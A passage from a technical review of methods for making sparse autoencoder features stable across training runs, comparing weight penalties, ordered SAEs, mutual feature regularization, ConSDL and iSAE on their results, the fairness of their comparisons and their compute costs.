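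They first tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 1,568 features and three seeds. Tied starting weights and decoder directions of length one, without a penalty, raised the share of features with a decoder match above 0.7 from 3.6% to 48%. But only 1.7% of features passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also tests the encoder. Adding the L2 penalty mainly made the encoders agree more. It raised the share passing the stricter rule to 22.5% of live features, but slightly lowered the share with a decoder match, to 43% of the whole dictionary.

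On Pythia 70M, the L2 penalty raised the share of live features that passed the strict rule from under 2% to about 35%, and their mean similarity from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. These are the largest gains of any method here, but the baseline is unusually poor. With 16,384 features in 512 dimensions, even unrelated dictionaries would have a mean similarity of almost 0.2. *Neighbor Crowding* found most features stable on the same model without any weight penalty, though its dictionary was half the size and was trained on a billion tokens. Jedryszek and Crook do not state how many tokens they used, and short training could explain why their baseline was less stable.

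The penalty also removed most of the dictionary. At $k = 40$, the regularized SAE had 1,699 live features and the unregularized one had 16,384. So 35% of the regularized SAE's features is about 600, while 2% of the unregularized SAE's is about 330. The number of shared features roughly doubled, or rose somewhat more if the baseline was well below 2%, which is a much smaller increase than the rise in percentage.

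A fair control would be an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features. Jedryszek and Crook did not train one, and they suspect that it would learn largely similar features. The penalty could still be useful for choosing the dictionary size automatically, though people looking for rare concepts might lose the features they need. The effect on reconstruction is also unclear. Regularized SAEs were often among the best in a comparison that included loss recovered, but the paper gives no figures for the SAEs in the stability test.

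Steering success rates also depend on which features are counted. Jedryszek and Crook added feature directions to the activations during text generation and had a language model judge whether the text moved towards the feature's concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. However, the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 features they sampled from the regularized SAE, because those features had no valid explanation. Counting them all as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%.

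### Putting the features in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, take up the fact that an SAE's features have no inherent order. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation from the whole dictionary and also from a few shorter lists, such as the first 100 features and the first 1,000. Their ordered SAE extends this to every possible length:

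$$L = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \le \ell} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to the first $\ell$ features. Swapping two features now changes the loss, so training favours putting the most useful ones first.

Putting features in a fixed order cannot by itself raise the usual stability scores, because they are computed by matching features regardless of order. It does make it easier for people to find a feature's counterpart, since a feature near the top of one dictionary should have its counterpart near the top of another. Any improvement in matched similarity has to come from a side effect, most likely that the first features get more training because they contribute to nearly every term of the loss. The last features contribute to only a few terms, so they may become less stable.

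Wang and colleagues present a theorem that the ordered loss recovers the true features exactly, from the most common to the rarest. The theorem assumes exactly sparse data and the spark condition, but it also needs an assumption about the features' strengths. Suppose that feature A is active on 10% of tokens with strength 1, feature B is active on another 5% with strength 10, and their directions are perpendicular. If only one feature can be kept, keeping A leaves an average squared error of 5, while keeping B leaves 0.1. The loss is therefore lower with B first, although A is more common.

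In Wang and colleagues' artificial data, strengths have the same distribution for every feature, so this problem does not arise. With 100 true features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had a mean similarity of 0.66 between runs and 0.81 to the true features. For ordinary SAEs, the figures were 0.57 and 0.48. The ordinary SAEs were more similar to each other than to the true features, which suggests that some of them had learned the same wrong directions. The ordered SAEs also had less than a third of the ordinary SAEs' reconstruction error, which surprised Wang and colleagues because the method restricts the possible solutions. In another experiment, based on Song and colleagues' artificial data, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as other types and had a higher error.

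On Gemma 2 2B, the features came out in a more consistent order than in Matryoshka SAEs, but their overall stability was lower. Only the earliest features were more stable, and the advantage over one Matryoshka version disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of the 4,096 features. Matryoshka SAEs are also a weak baseline for stability, since they were the least consistent of the six types that Choi and colleagues tested.

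### Training several SAEs to agree

The most direct approach is to train SAEs side by side and penalise differences between their features. Marks and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as Mutual Feature Regularization. The motivation, according to Jedryszek and Crook, is that features found by several runs are more likely to be real. *Aligned Training* notes that training two SAEs this way doubles the amount of training required.

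The penalty makes agreement within a group hard to interpret. Two SAEs that influence each other during training are not independent, so a feature that both contain may have arisen by chance in one and spread to the other. To measure stability, researchers would have to train several groups separately and compare SAEs from different groups.

### How fair the comparisons are

In the table, "seeds differ" means the researchers describe the runs as having different random seeds. The chance levels are estimates based on the number of features and dimensions, because the papers don't report chance levels for these stability scores.

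| Method and model | Starting points | Activations centred | L0 | Dictionary size | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training, Gemma 2 2B | Seeds differ | Not stated | Equal | Equal, but fewer dead features | 0.1 |
| Weight penalty, Pythia 70M | Seeds differ | Not stated | Equal | Equal at first; 1,699 and 16,384 live features at $k = 40$ | 0.2 |
| ConSDL, four models | Starting weights and data order differ | Not stated | Within about 15% | Equal | 0.15 |
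| iSAE, Pythia 160M | Seeds differ, including for starting weights | Approximately | Equal | Equal | 0.15 |
| Ordered SAE, Gemma 2 2B | Seeds differ | Not stated | Equal | Equal | 0.1 |

Identical starting dictionaries explained the result for archetypal SAEs, but they don't appear to explain the result of any method here. A plot of similarity from the first training step would settle the question, but only *Aligned Training* describes one that compares the new method with an ordinary SAE.

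In the iSAE experiments, the SAE subtracts an offset that is initialized to a kind of average of the activations, so its features are unlikely to share a large common component. In the other experiments, such a component could make the chance levels in the table too low. It would probably affect both sides of a comparison, but perhaps not equally.

Training length may also have differed between the ordered SAE and the Matryoshka SAEs. The ordered SAE reconstructed activations slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. If the ordered SAE's checkpoints came from later in training, its runs had more time to become alike.

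### Compute costs and independent tests

Aligned training and weight penalties add very little computation. Brzozowski and Chung report that a run on 50 million tokens takes about 13 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. The iSAE penalty adds negligible time. Nelson and colleagues say that the five-step encoder adds 10–15%, but they also give total times of about five hours with it and four hours for TopK, which is an increase of about 25%.

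On Pythia 160M, training ConSDL takes 8 to 10 times as long per token as training a TopK SAE, not counting the time to run the language model. With 12,288 features and 500 million tokens, training takes about 87 minutes instead of 9. ConSDL is also slower after training because it has to repeat the search for every new activation. Computing the strengths takes about 20 times as long as with a TopK encoder.

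Choi and colleagues gave every method the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of compute. With ten times the compute, one could train a TopK SAE on ten times as many tokens, or train ten SAEs and pool the features that reappear. Training on more tokens is enough to make runs more alike. Until someone compares ConSDL with these options, it is hard to say whether it is the best use of the extra compute.

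Of these methods, only the iSAE was tested independently in the other papers, as one of six baselines used by Choi and colleagues. They confirmed its gain for directions, with an average similarity over four models of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for TopK. Their main results for strengths contradict Nelson and colleagues, with an average correlation of 0.43 for the iSAE and 0.69 for TopK.

That second result may not be reliable. In the full results for one CLIP setting, the iSAE has a correlation of 0.37, behind TopK at 0.50. In a separate check of the matching method, apparently at the same setting, it has 0.59, ahead of TopK. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible cause is the treatment of signs, since two iSAE runs can learn the same feature with opposite directions, and its strengths in the two runs then correlate negatively unless the signs are aligned first. This would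 not explain why ConSDL's correlation also differs, at 0.66 in one table and 0.74 in another.

Choi and colleagues also tried to include archetypal SAEs and the earlier method of Pacela and colleagues, but could not get stable enough results from either. The evidence in these papers for aligned training, weight penalties, ordered SAEs and ConSDL comes only from the groups that proposed them, and none of the papers compares any two of these four methods.
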